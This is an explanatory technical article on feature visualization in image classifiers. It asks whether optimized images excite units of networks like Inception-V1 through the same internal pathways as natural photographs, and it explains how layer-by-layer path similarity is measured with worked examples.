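# Whether neural networks process optimized visualizations along the same pathways as natural images

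## What a feature visualization is and what it is assumed to show

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one component of a trained network, and a program gradually adjusts an image to make that component respond as strongly as possible. The resulting synthetic image is also called a feature visualization. It often contains something recognizable, such as fur, wheels or a cluster of eyes, which researchers take as a clue to what the component responds to in ordinary photographs. The technique is one of the older tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

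### Units, channels and activations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns a score for each category in its training data. It computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Many networks use the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training sets the weights, and feature visualization is done afterward, when the weights no longer change.

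In a convolutional network most of these sums are local. A small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the output of the previous layer and computes the same sum at every position, so that one filter yields a whole map of numbers. That map is a channel, and a single number in it, at one position, is a neuron. The word "unit" covers both. The value a unit takes for a given picture is its activation, and all the values in a layer together form the layer's activation vector. The last layer has no maps: each of its units scores one object class, and such a unit is a class unit. A function named softmax then turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities,

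pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Much of the literature on feature visualization uses one network, Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Going Deeper With Convolutions*) and won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge used 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The copy of the network used in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the right class its highest score for about 69% of validation images and places it among the top five for about 89%.

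Researchers have a rough map of what the layers of Inception-V1 respond to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. Most units in the first layer respond to edges at particular orientations or to color contrasts. The third layer has units for lines and tiny curves, and the fifth has units for the boundaries between objects, for parting fur and, crudely, for very small heads. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarizes the progression as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. This map is based largely on feature visualizations themselves, although Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs and the weights between layers.

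### Activation maximization

The procedure that makes the pictures is activation maximization. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image x. The aim is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

the image for which f is largest. The program starts from random noise. It runs the noise through the network, reads off f(x), and computes the derivative of f with respect to every number in the image, by the same backward pass that training uses to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. The derivative tells it, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the activation, and by how much. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the favorable direction,

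x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step, and starts over with the new image. After some hundreds or thousands of rounds it stops. Because f is not a simple hill with one peak, the program can promise only a local maximum.

The function f can be defined in different ways. For a channel, f is usually the sum or mean of the activations over the whole map, which is why visualizations of channels tend to show one motif repeated across the picture. For a class, most people maximize the class unit's score before the softmax rather than the probability after it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that a probability can be high merely because the scores of the other classes are low. Maximizing the probability of "ladybug" may therefore mainly lower the scores of the other classes.

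Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They kept the image at a fixed overall magnitude by rescaling it after each step to the average magnitude of the training examples. Without this constraint, a program could increase a first-layer unit's weighted sum of pixels indefinitely by raising the contrast. Their networks were small by later standards, with three hidden layers, and were trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. To their surprise, nine different random starts led to roughly the same pattern for most units. The agreement broke down when they moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and they wondered whether the method had worked only because the data were so simple.

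On large networks the plain procedure fails in a different way. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that it produces an image full of noise and fine, nonsensical patterns to which the unit nevertheless responds strongly. Such patterns are called "high-frequency" because their values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain comparatively little of this, but the derivative contains a lot. Part of the cause seems to be how networks shrink their maps. When a filter moves two positions at a time, it covers some pixels more often than their neighbors, and the backward pass turns this unevenness into a checkerboard. Olah and his co-authors say they do not fully understand the rest. They connect the patterns with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, and they describe the noisy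 images as a kind of cheating, "finding ways to activate neurons that don't occur in real life".

### The remedies

Two remedies have become standard. The first changes what the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a pixel or two across, and the Fourier transform F converts between pixels and waves. The program updates a set of wave coefficients z instead of the pixels, and produces the image as x = F⁻¹(z). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also scale the waves so that all frequencies start on an equal footing, and they remove the correlations between color channels. Fine patterns then grow more slowly relative to coarse ones, but they can still appear, because a change of coordinates alters which direction is steepest without moving the maxima of f. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the optimization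 or also leads it to different maxima.

Random transformations are the second remedy. Before every step the program shifts, rescales and rotates the image by small random amounts. A pattern that excites the unit only when each pixel sits in exactly the right place loses its effect under a shift of one pixel, so over many steps it gains nothing, while a curve or an ear survives. With both remedies in place the update reads

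z ← z + η ∇f(τ(F⁻¹(z))),

where τ is the transformation drawn for that step and the gradient is taken with respect to z. The 2017 recipe is quite specific. It pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding, and it does this 2,560 times.

Early optimized images were hard to recognize, so researchers tried several remedies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) combined several new regularizers, which are extra terms or operations that push the image toward a more natural look. Some researchers penalized differences between neighboring pixels or blurred the image during optimization. Others, from 2016, generated the image with a second network that had learned what photographs look like. Google's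 DeepDream, also from 2015, maximizes the response of a whole layer at once and made this style of picture famous.

Olah and his co-authors arrange all these methods on a scale by the strength of their regularization. With no regularization, optimization produces noisy adversarial patterns. At the other end, the researcher synthesizes nothing and picks the photographs that excite the unit most. Using a generator network is close to picking photographs and gives the most realistic results, but it is hard to know which parts of the picture come from the unit under study and which from the generator. Olah and his co-authors deliberately use fairly weak regularization in their own method. They say this avoids misleading correlations but is "less connected to real use".

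### What its proponents expected

Erhan and colleagues modestly suggested that the pattern that excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Expectations had grown by 2017, when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert opened their article by stating that feature visualization lets us see how GoogLeNet builds up its understanding of images over many layers. This claim concerns the process inside the network as well as single units.

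They also argue that synthetic images have an advantage over photographs because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Suppose a unit responds to golf balls. Nearly all the photographs that activate it most will show grass as well as golf balls, so they can't show whether the grass matters. Optimization that starts from noise should add grass only if grass raises the activation. The later Distill article *Curve Detectors* applies the same reasoning to units in Inception-V1 that respond to curves. Running such a unit "in reverse" produces a curve, and the article presents this as part of the evidence for a causal link.

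Proponents of feature visualization knew that a single image could mislead. One unit in the middle of GoogLeNet yields an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader might conclude that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and his co-authors generated several visualizations at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. Another unit responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The article concludes that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommends it as one building block among several. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues were more cautious. They compared a visualization to a variable name in a program, a handy label that replaces an arbitrary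 number, and said it does not capture everything a neuron does.

### The assumption about routes

These caveats concern what a picture leaves out. There is a further assumption that usually goes unstated. If a visualization is to explain how the network handles photographs, it has to excite the target unit through roughly the same pathway as photographs do, meaning the same earlier units and connections. A high value of f(x*) shows that the optimization succeeded, but not which pathway produced the activation. Thousands of other units lie between the pixels and a class unit of Inception-V1, and the program could use any of them.

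In a paper first posted in 2023, Geirhos and colleagues argue that if a class unit responds to cats, a good visualization of it should show typical cat features, and the earlier units that respond to paws in photographs of cats should also respond to the visualization. They tested this in Inception-V1 and found that it does not hold for most of the network.

The question is still relevant because people still make these images. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the Fourier method with random transformations to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Visualizing the ladybug class unit produced red and black spots in all four networks, though the transformer's images were more diffuse.

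Much recent work has moved from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept activation vectors, the directions that a simple classifier learns in order to tell pictures with a concept, such as "car", from pictures without it. They showed that such a classifier can score well without having learned the concept, and used the 2017 recipe to see what the directions represented instead. The "car" direction represented roads and vegetation, among other things. The researchers cite the doubts that Geirhos and colleagues raised but still use the method. They also checked its results against photographs and found that the two agreed.

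Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of direction to maximize. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained to express a layer's activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Each entry, or feature, is intended to represent only one thing. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximized one such feature in an image classifier, and the image changed from noise to circles and then to the dimpled surface of a golf ball. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images, again using small random shifts, rotations and scalings. Maximizing one feature produced colored strokes running diagonally across the picture, and the photographs and paintings that activated it shared only a diagonal composition. The optimized image raised that feature's activation to 10.6, compared with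 a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. However, high activation did not guarantee a readable image. The image optimized for a raw channel of the same layer raised its activation to 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5, but showed a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers. *ADAPT* (2026) extends the idea to language models by searching for text that activates a chosen feature.

Some of this work uses the images to check another method. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a way to explain a classifier's decision in words, such as "vibrant blue plumage". To verify that the direction behind the phrase has the right meaning, the paper synthesizes an image whose activations lie further along that direction, and finds blue feathers in it. How much this confirms about the classifier's treatment of real birds depends on how the synthetic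 feathers produce those activations.

The question is whether a network processes an optimized visualization along the same pathways as the natural images it is meant to explain. If not, what can the visualization still reveal about a unit's ordinary function?

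## How two images can excite the same unit by different routes

A unit's activation is a single number computed from many others, and nobody can recover the inputs from the sum. Before its nonlinearity, a unit computes

u = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c,

where the h's are the activations of earlier units, the w's are weights and c is a constant. Each term wᵢhᵢ is the contribution of one earlier unit. A class unit in Inception-V1 adds up 1,024 such terms, so a vast range of activation patterns one layer down would produce the same score. Each of those patterns could in turn have arisen in many ways further back.

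### A two-route example

Suppose that two earlier units have activations a = x₁ and b = x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure how much of two visual patterns an image contains. The target unit computes

u = a + 2b.

A typical photograph is x = (0.9, 0.05). It gives u = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, with 90% coming from a. Activation maximization finds the input that maximizes u among inputs of length 1, where x₁² + x₂² = 1. The gradient of u is (1, 2) everywhere, so the best input points in that direction and is x* = (1, 2)/√5, or about (0.447, 0.894). It gives u = 2.24, with 80% coming from b. The visualization therefore shows mainly b's pattern, even though a contributes most of the activation on typical photographs.

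| Input | x | From a | From b | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph | (0.9, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Strongest input of length 1 | (0.447, 0.894) | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Smallest input that reaches u = 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the optimizer starts from zero and stops as soon as it reaches the photograph's activation level. It still gets 80% of that activation from b, because it moves along (1, 2) from the first step. The mismatch therefore does not come from activating the unit more strongly than the photograph does.

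The visualization is also accurate about the unit, because b drives u twice as strongly as a does. This fits Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's claim that optimization separates causes from things that merely accompany them. But b is barely active on photographs. Deleting b would reduce the response to the photograph only from 1.0 to 0.9, while the response to the visualization would fall from 2.24 to 0.45.

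Geirhos and colleagues built networks so that their visualizations are unrelated to their behavior on photographs, which proves that the two can be separated. Networks are not usually trained to do this, so it matters whether ordinary training also produces connections like the one from b.

### Why training leaves unused routes open

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. On the photograph above, each training step moves a's weight eighteen times as far as b's. If b were exactly zero on every training photograph, its weight would keep its random initial value.

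Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for small networks. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and their data occupy only some of the directions in input space, as the points on a sheet of paper occupy only two of a room's three dimensions. The part of each hidden unit's weights that points away from the sheet never changes during training. As a result, the output stays sensitive to directions in which the data never vary. At any input on the sheet, the gradient along the unused directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

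√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input directions are unused. With half the units active and half the directions unused, this comes to about 0.35, however large the network is. When the unused directions far outnumber the hidden units, they also prove that a small push along those directions reverses the network's classification.

Photographs vary little along many directions in pixel space, although they do not lie on a flat sheet. In CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs made up of 3,072 numbers each, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance.

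In the same setting, starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large ones reduces the leftover weights and makes the network less sensitive to the unused directions. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) shows that noise in those directions also constrains the weights, given enough training data. Real photographs contain some noise of this kind, so the weight on a unit like b is more likely to be loosely constrained than entirely free.

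A network can have this problem and still do well on test data. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a task on which a network can classify every test example correctly even though, for half of the examples, its gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which the data vary.

Activation maximization then uses whatever routes remain, because the gradient does not indicate whether photographs ever vary in the direction it points. Random shifts and rotations block routes that depend on exact pixel positions, but b's pattern may survive them as well as a's. Some later methods add a penalty that keeps the image's activations close to those of natural images, but the 2017 recipe does not.

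### Interference between features

In the example, a and b are separate units with separate meanings. Trained networks are usually messier, because they seem to represent more features than they have units. They can do this by giving each feature a direction in the layer's activation space and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the layer's activation vector is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and a later unit that reads off feature j receives

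vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the interference. It stays small on photographs because each photograph activates few features.

An optimizer faces no such limit. Suppose that every overlap vⱼ·vᵢ is either 0.1 or −0.1. A photograph that activates five other features at strength 1 shifts the reading for feature j by at most 0.5, and usually by less because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. An optimizer that picks fifty features with an overlap of 0.1 and activates each at half strength adds 2.5 without using feature j. Networks can learn thresholds that suppress small amounts of interference, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that coordinated interference can exceed them.

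Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which attackers make by much the same gradient ascent used for optimized visualizations. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained toy networks that had to pass the evidence for many classes through fewer dimensions. They calculated the most effective attack from the resulting overlaps and compared it with the attack that gradient ascent found. The two nearly matched, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

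They then tested vision transformers on small photographs. An attack that turned a truck into a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when ten classes had to share two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when the classes had ten dimensions (0.16). The two-dimensional network was only 59% accurate, against 89% for the ten-dimensional one. But the effect also appeared without a forced bottleneck. As the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Penalizing weights may thus have opposite effects, shrinking the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe but also crowding features into fewer dimensions, where they interfere more.

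Stevinson and colleagues' most relevant argument for feature visualization is that inputs which exploit interference will generally differ from photographs, because photographs don't activate features in the combinations needed to exploit it.

Gorton and Lewis found a sign of this when they used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet18, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In the network's last stage, unaltered photographs activated about 126 features on average, and strongly attacked versions activated about 351. A weaker attack with only one gradient step hardly changed that count. In toy networks, they could also vary the amount of superposition directly, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. They couldn't do this in ResNet18, where they could show only that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better in networks hardened against attacks,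 which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

Connections between features can interfere as well. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe connections that exist only because features share units. These "interference weights" do carry signals, but they don't help the network and may harm it. The note mentions a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples.

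Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found specific cases in a one-layer network trained to predict text. The largest direct connection from the fragment "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. On real text, other signals usually outweigh this connection, so it has little effect on the predictions. This is close to the situation of b, where there is a large weight on a route that the data give no reason to use. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output also barely worsened the network's predictions.

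These results make it plausible that feature visualizations excite units by unusual routes, but that is still an inference. They show that gradient ascent can find combinations of features that natural inputs do not produce, and that overlap can explain which ones it finds. However, an adversarial example is a barely altered photograph, often one that works only if each pixel stays in place, whereas a feature visualization starts from noise and has to withstand constant shifting and rotation. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't required for it, and their main results on photographs concern overlaps among class units, not units in the middle of a network. The two-route example involves no superposition. If visualizations do take unusual routes, as Geirhos and colleagues' measurements in Inception-V1 suggest, interference and poorly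 constrained weights are both candidate explanations.

### When photographs take several routes

So far every photograph has excited the target unit through *a*. Many real units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that several circuits share such a unit, where a circuit is a subset of units and connections that carries out one computation.

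To test this, researchers took the 100 photographs that most excited each unit near the end of several ResNets. For each photograph, they calculated how much every unit in the previous layer contributed to the target unit's activation, by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by the derivative of the target's activation with respect to it. They grouped photographs with similar contributions. One unit's photographs separated into shaggy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. Because the clustering method returns two groups whether or not two exist, the researchers checked the groups with CLIP, a separate network that can measure how similar two images are. Grouping by contributions produced more coherent sets than grouping by activations. Some units, such as one that responds to lines, seemed to have only one meaning.

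In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied channel 1660, near the end of a ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average contributions of its inputs to the two responses had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. To test whether the responses took separate routes, the researchers made one copy of the channel for each object and removed the incoming connections that mattered mainly for the other object. On new photographs, the clock copy responded to clocks much as the original channel did and barely to cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy did the reverse.

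The same held on average for all the channels they treated. The copies kept 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own classes and fell slightly below zero for the other class. These results show that the difference in routes affects the response, but not how common such channels are, because they had selected channels whose contributions differed between classes. The original channel's visualization mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks, while the copies' visualizations largely separated the two, although some cauliflower remained in the clock image.

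*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that does this without class labels, and applies it to DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The method groups a unit's strongest responses by the contributions that produced them, with the number of groups determined by the data. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. One unit was split into two subunits and another into four. Across the layer, a score for the similarity of the images that most excite a unit rose from 36 to 65, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Because the sum is exact, the subunits only rearrange connections that were already in the network. Like the two earlier methods, this one traces contributions back only one layer, so it does not show where the routes first diverge.

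Inception-V1 also has units of this kind. Unit 359 in its fifth layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to split it, mainly into two features that each respond to one of the curves and a third that responds to both. The third weakened as the researchers increased the penalty for using many features, so they suspect it was an artifact. Their method separates activation patterns within a layer but doesn't trace the connections leading to them, so this is weaker evidence for separate routes than the experiments on ResNets.

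A unit with several meanings has no single natural pathway to compare a visualization with. Suppose the unit u = a + 2b also responds to a second group of photographs, with x = (0.1, 0.45). They too give u = 1.0, but 90% of it comes from b. The visualization gets 80% of its activation from b, so it describes this second group quite well but is misleading about the first. Averaging the two groups gives (0.5, 0.25), where each earlier unit contributes half of the activation, but no photograph activates the unit in this way. A fair comparison would have to treat each group separately.

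Class units are an easier case because their photographs at least share a label. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) studied VGG-16, a large convolutional network, on small pictures of objects and digits. They found that images from the same category had more consistent main pathways than images from different categories. Pathways still vary somewhat within a category, so the similarity between two photographs of the same class is a more realistic standard for a visualization than a perfect match.

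## How path similarity is measured layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues compare visualizations of a class with photographs of the same class in every layer of Inception-V1. They judge each result against how closely the photographs resemble one another in that layer. This gives a curve over the depth of the network instead of a single score.

They studied class units because it is clear what these should respond to: the crocodile unit, for example, should respond to crocodiles. ImageNet's labels also identify which photographs to use. For a unit in the middle of the network, a researcher would first have to find out what it responds to. Class units are also in the last layer, so the path to them passes through all the earlier layers. However, the results may not carry over to units in the middle of the network, which researchers also visualize.

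### From paths to activations

The units and connections of Inception-V1 form a directed graph without loops, in which signals move only from the image toward the output. Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a part of this graph that runs from the input to the unit under study. A path can contain many units in each layer, so it isn't a single line through the network.

To measure how far two paths overlap in a layer, one can mark each unit with a 1 if it belongs to a path and a 0 if it does not, and then correlate the two lists of marks. Suppose that a layer has 100 units and that each path contains 20 of them. If the paths share k units, the correlation is

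(k/100 − 0.04) / 0.16.

Two paths picked at random share four units on average, which gives a correlation of 0. Sharing 12 units gives 0.5, and sharing all 20 gives 1. Two paths with no units in common have a correlation of −0.25, because they overlap less than expected by chance.

In a real network, units are active to different degrees, so they can't be sorted cleanly into those in a pathway and those outside it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore replace the ones and zeros with the units' activations. Each image then has one activation vector per layer, and the path similarity of two images in a layer is the correlation between their vectors for that layer.

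Images that take similar paths should produce similar activations, and so a high correlation. A low correlation is therefore evidence that two images take different paths, but a high one does not establish that they share a path, partly because a unit can be very active and still contribute little to the target. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues call their test a sanity check. A visualization method that fails it has a serious problem, but one that passes may still be unreliable for other reasons.

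### Ranks, raw values and angles

There are several ways to correlate two vectors. Geirhos and colleagues mainly use Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it, one sorts the values in each vector and replaces each value with its rank, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy, which matters after a ReLU, where many values are exactly zero. The Spearman correlation is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

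ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks.

Pearson's correlation of the raw activations reaches 1 only if one image's activations are an increasing linear function of the other's, whereas Spearman's reaches 1 whenever the units have the same order of activation for both images. Geirhos and colleagues prefer Spearman's because they want to know whether two images activate the same units, regardless of whether the relationship is linear.

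Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values, as *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) points out in a comparison of measures for word vectors. An outlier's rank can't exceed the number of values, however large the outlier is. For example, five units might have activations (1, 2, 3, 4, 50) on one image and (4, 3, 2, 1, 60) on another. The fifth unit has by far the largest activation on both images, while the other four are in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is 0.995. The ranks are (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (4, 3, 2, 1, 5), so Σd² is 20 and Spearman's correlation is exactly 0.

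If the fifth unit supplies nearly all of the target's activation, the two images reach the target by much the same route, and Pearson's correlation describes them more accurately than the rank correlation of 0. Ranking gives a change in order among weakly active units as much weight as one among strongly active units, and in a large layer the weak units may far outnumber the strong.

A third option is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) notes that Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity of the vectors after subtracting each one's mean, and Spearman's is Pearson's computed on ranks. Without subtracting the means, vectors can have a high cosine similarity just because all their entries are positive. The vectors (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine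 similarity of 0.98, although one rises exactly where the other falls and their Pearson correlation is −1. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so cosine similarity can't drop below 0 in those layers.

Geirhos and colleagues don't explain why they prefer Spearman's correlation to cosine similarity; their point about linearity concerns Pearson's correlation. But they report reaching the same conclusions with all three measures. Cosine similarity's high baseline also matters less once the scores are rescaled against photographs of unrelated classes.

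### Why position counts

An activation vector contains every neuron of a layer separately, not one number per channel. According to *Going deeper with convolutions*, the first convolution of Inception-V1 produces 64 channels, each with a map of 112 by 112 positions. Its activation vector therefore has

112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816

entries, and the correlation compares them position by position.

For example, a channel with four positions that responds to vertical edges might give (1, 0, 0, 0) for an image with an edge on the far left and (0, 0, 0, 1) for one with the same edge on the far right. The correlation between the two maps is −1/3, even though the channel responds to the same pattern in both images. Averaging each map to a single number before comparing would give 0.25 for both and hide the difference in position.

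Path similarity thus depends on where features appear as well as which features appear. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, which lowers their similarity to each other, but the rescaling accounts only for the variation that photographs normally have. A visualization that scattered several crocodile heads across the frame could get a low score in a layer for its unusual layout, even if it activated the same channels as the photographs.

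Position matters less toward the end of the network, where the maps are smaller. The last Inception module (a block of parallel convolutions) has 1,024 channels, each with only 7 by 7 positions. A final pooling step averages each map to one number, so the vector just before the class units has no positions to compare.

### Two baselines and a scale

A raw correlation is hard to interpret by itself. If some channels are more active than others on almost every image, any two images will have correlated activation vectors, including an airplane and a crocodile. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compute three average similarities in each layer:

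- s_same, between photographs of the same class;
- s_diff, between photographs of different classes;
- s_vis, between photographs of a class and visualizations of that class.

The first two serve as baselines for the third. The normalized path similarity is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

The similarity score is 1 if the visualizations resemble the photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble them no more than photographs of some other class do. A visualization can score below 0, or above 1 if it is closer to the photographs of its class than they are, on average, to one another.

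The following values are invented. They describe two layers that differ only in how similar photographs of one class are.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| s_same | 0.30 | 0.215 |
| s_diff | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| s_vis | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Normalized similarity | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Normalized similarity if s_vis were 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.33 |

In layer A, the visualizations are hardly more similar to the photographs than unrelated photographs would be. In layer B, they seem to be two thirds of the way to a natural match, although s_vis is the same. An error of 0.01 in s_vis would shift the score by 0.10 in layer A and by 0.67 in layer B. The score is therefore unstable in layers where the two baselines are nearly equal, which happens when photographs of one class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes.

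Geirhos and colleagues exclude layers in which the baselines differ by less than 0.01, which they say affected only a tiny number of layers. This removes the worst cases but would keep layer B, which has a gap of 0.015.

Subtraction avoids the problem of dividing by a small number. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the Pearson version of the measure to images optimized from a photograph instead of from noise. Because the correlations varied a great deal between neighboring layers of different types, one of its plots shows only how far the correlations for the optimized images lie above or below s_same. With the invented values, this difference would be −0.09 in layer A and −0.005 in layer B. But the difference can be misleading, because it makes the visualizations look almost natural in layer B, even though photographs of unrelated classes would score only −0.015 there.

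Either kind of score is easier to judge next to the raw similarities. Geirhos and colleagues plot these as well, for all three measures.

### The images and the number of comparisons

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, which is far too many to compare pair by pair in this way. There are 499,500 pairs of different classes and 50 × 50 pairs of photographs for each of them. Geirhos and colleagues count 138 layers and sub-layers in the network, so the different-class baseline alone would require

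138 × 50 × 50 × 499,500 ≈ 172 billion

correlations. One Spearman correlation in the largest layer takes about a third of a second. At three per second, the whole job would take about 1,800 years. This is an overestimate, since most layers are smaller than the largest one, but the full comparison would still be impractical.

They therefore drew ten classes at random. They give both the random seed (42) and the class numbers (20, 71, 102, 106, 121, 270, 435, 614, 700 and 860), so anyone repeating the experiment can use the same classes. They made ten visualizations for each class with Lucent, a software library that implements the 2017 recipe. The library's default in their experiments was 512 optimization steps.

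They also removed every photograph that the network misclassified, reasoning that the class unit isn't selective for such an image. The network is right about 69% of the time, so a typical class would keep roughly 35 of its 50 photographs. Finally, they computed the Spearman and Pearson correlations for only a fraction of the remaining pairs. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of pairs compared, assuming 35 photographs per class and counting each pair once.

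| Comparison | Pairs used | Estimated pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the same class | every 10th | 600 |
| Photographs of different classes | every 100th | 550 |
| Photographs and visualizations of their class | every 5th | 700 |

The fractions give the three averages similar numbers of pairs. Over 138 layers, this comes to about 255,000 correlations, which take roughly a day to compute at three per second. Cosine similarity is much faster, so they used every pair from the ten classes for that measure.

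A replication could avoid most of this subsampling. Much of the time in a rank correlation goes to sorting, and each image needs sorting only once per layer. Let z be an image's list of ranks, shifted to have a mean of zero and scaled to length 1. The Spearman correlation of two images is then the dot product of their z's, and the average over all pairs from two classes is the dot product of the classes' average z's. For photographs of the same class, the average must also exclude each photograph's correlation with itself. Covering all 50,000 photographs in 138 layers requires 6.9 million rankings, which would take less than a month at three per second.

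Adding more classes would help more than adding more pairs. Ten classes are 1% of ImageNet, and the choice of classes affects the zero point of the scale, because two breeds of dog presumably have more similar activations than a dog and a bathtub. *Feature Accentuation* used 50 random classes and 1,751 correctly classified photographs. Each of its optimized images started from one of these photographs, so the comparison excluded the image's similarity to that photograph, which would have been trivially high.

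### From scores to a curve

Inception-V1 has 22 layers with trained weights, but Geirhos and colleagues count 138 layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* puts the number of separate building blocks at about 100 and notes that it depends on the software. Geirhos and colleagues' count is fine enough to include values from before a ReLU, such as the output of the first convolution, which is the largest entry on their list.

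Because of this, neighboring points on the curve are not independent measurements. A ReLU keeps the order of the positive values and turns all the negative ones into ties, so the vectors before and after it are closely related. A point is also not always deeper in the network than the one before it, because each Inception module spreads six convolutions over parallel branches.

To reduce noise, Geirhos and colleagues smooth the visualization scores with a moving average over seven layers. If a layer like B scored 0.67 and its six neighbors scored 0.10, the smoothed value would be

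(0.67 + 6 × 0.10) / 7 ≈ 0.18.

Smoothing reduces the effect of isolated layers with unstable scores on the curve. It would also flatten a real jump confined to one or two layers, so the curve is better for showing broad trends across the network's depth than for locating the exact layer where similarity changes.

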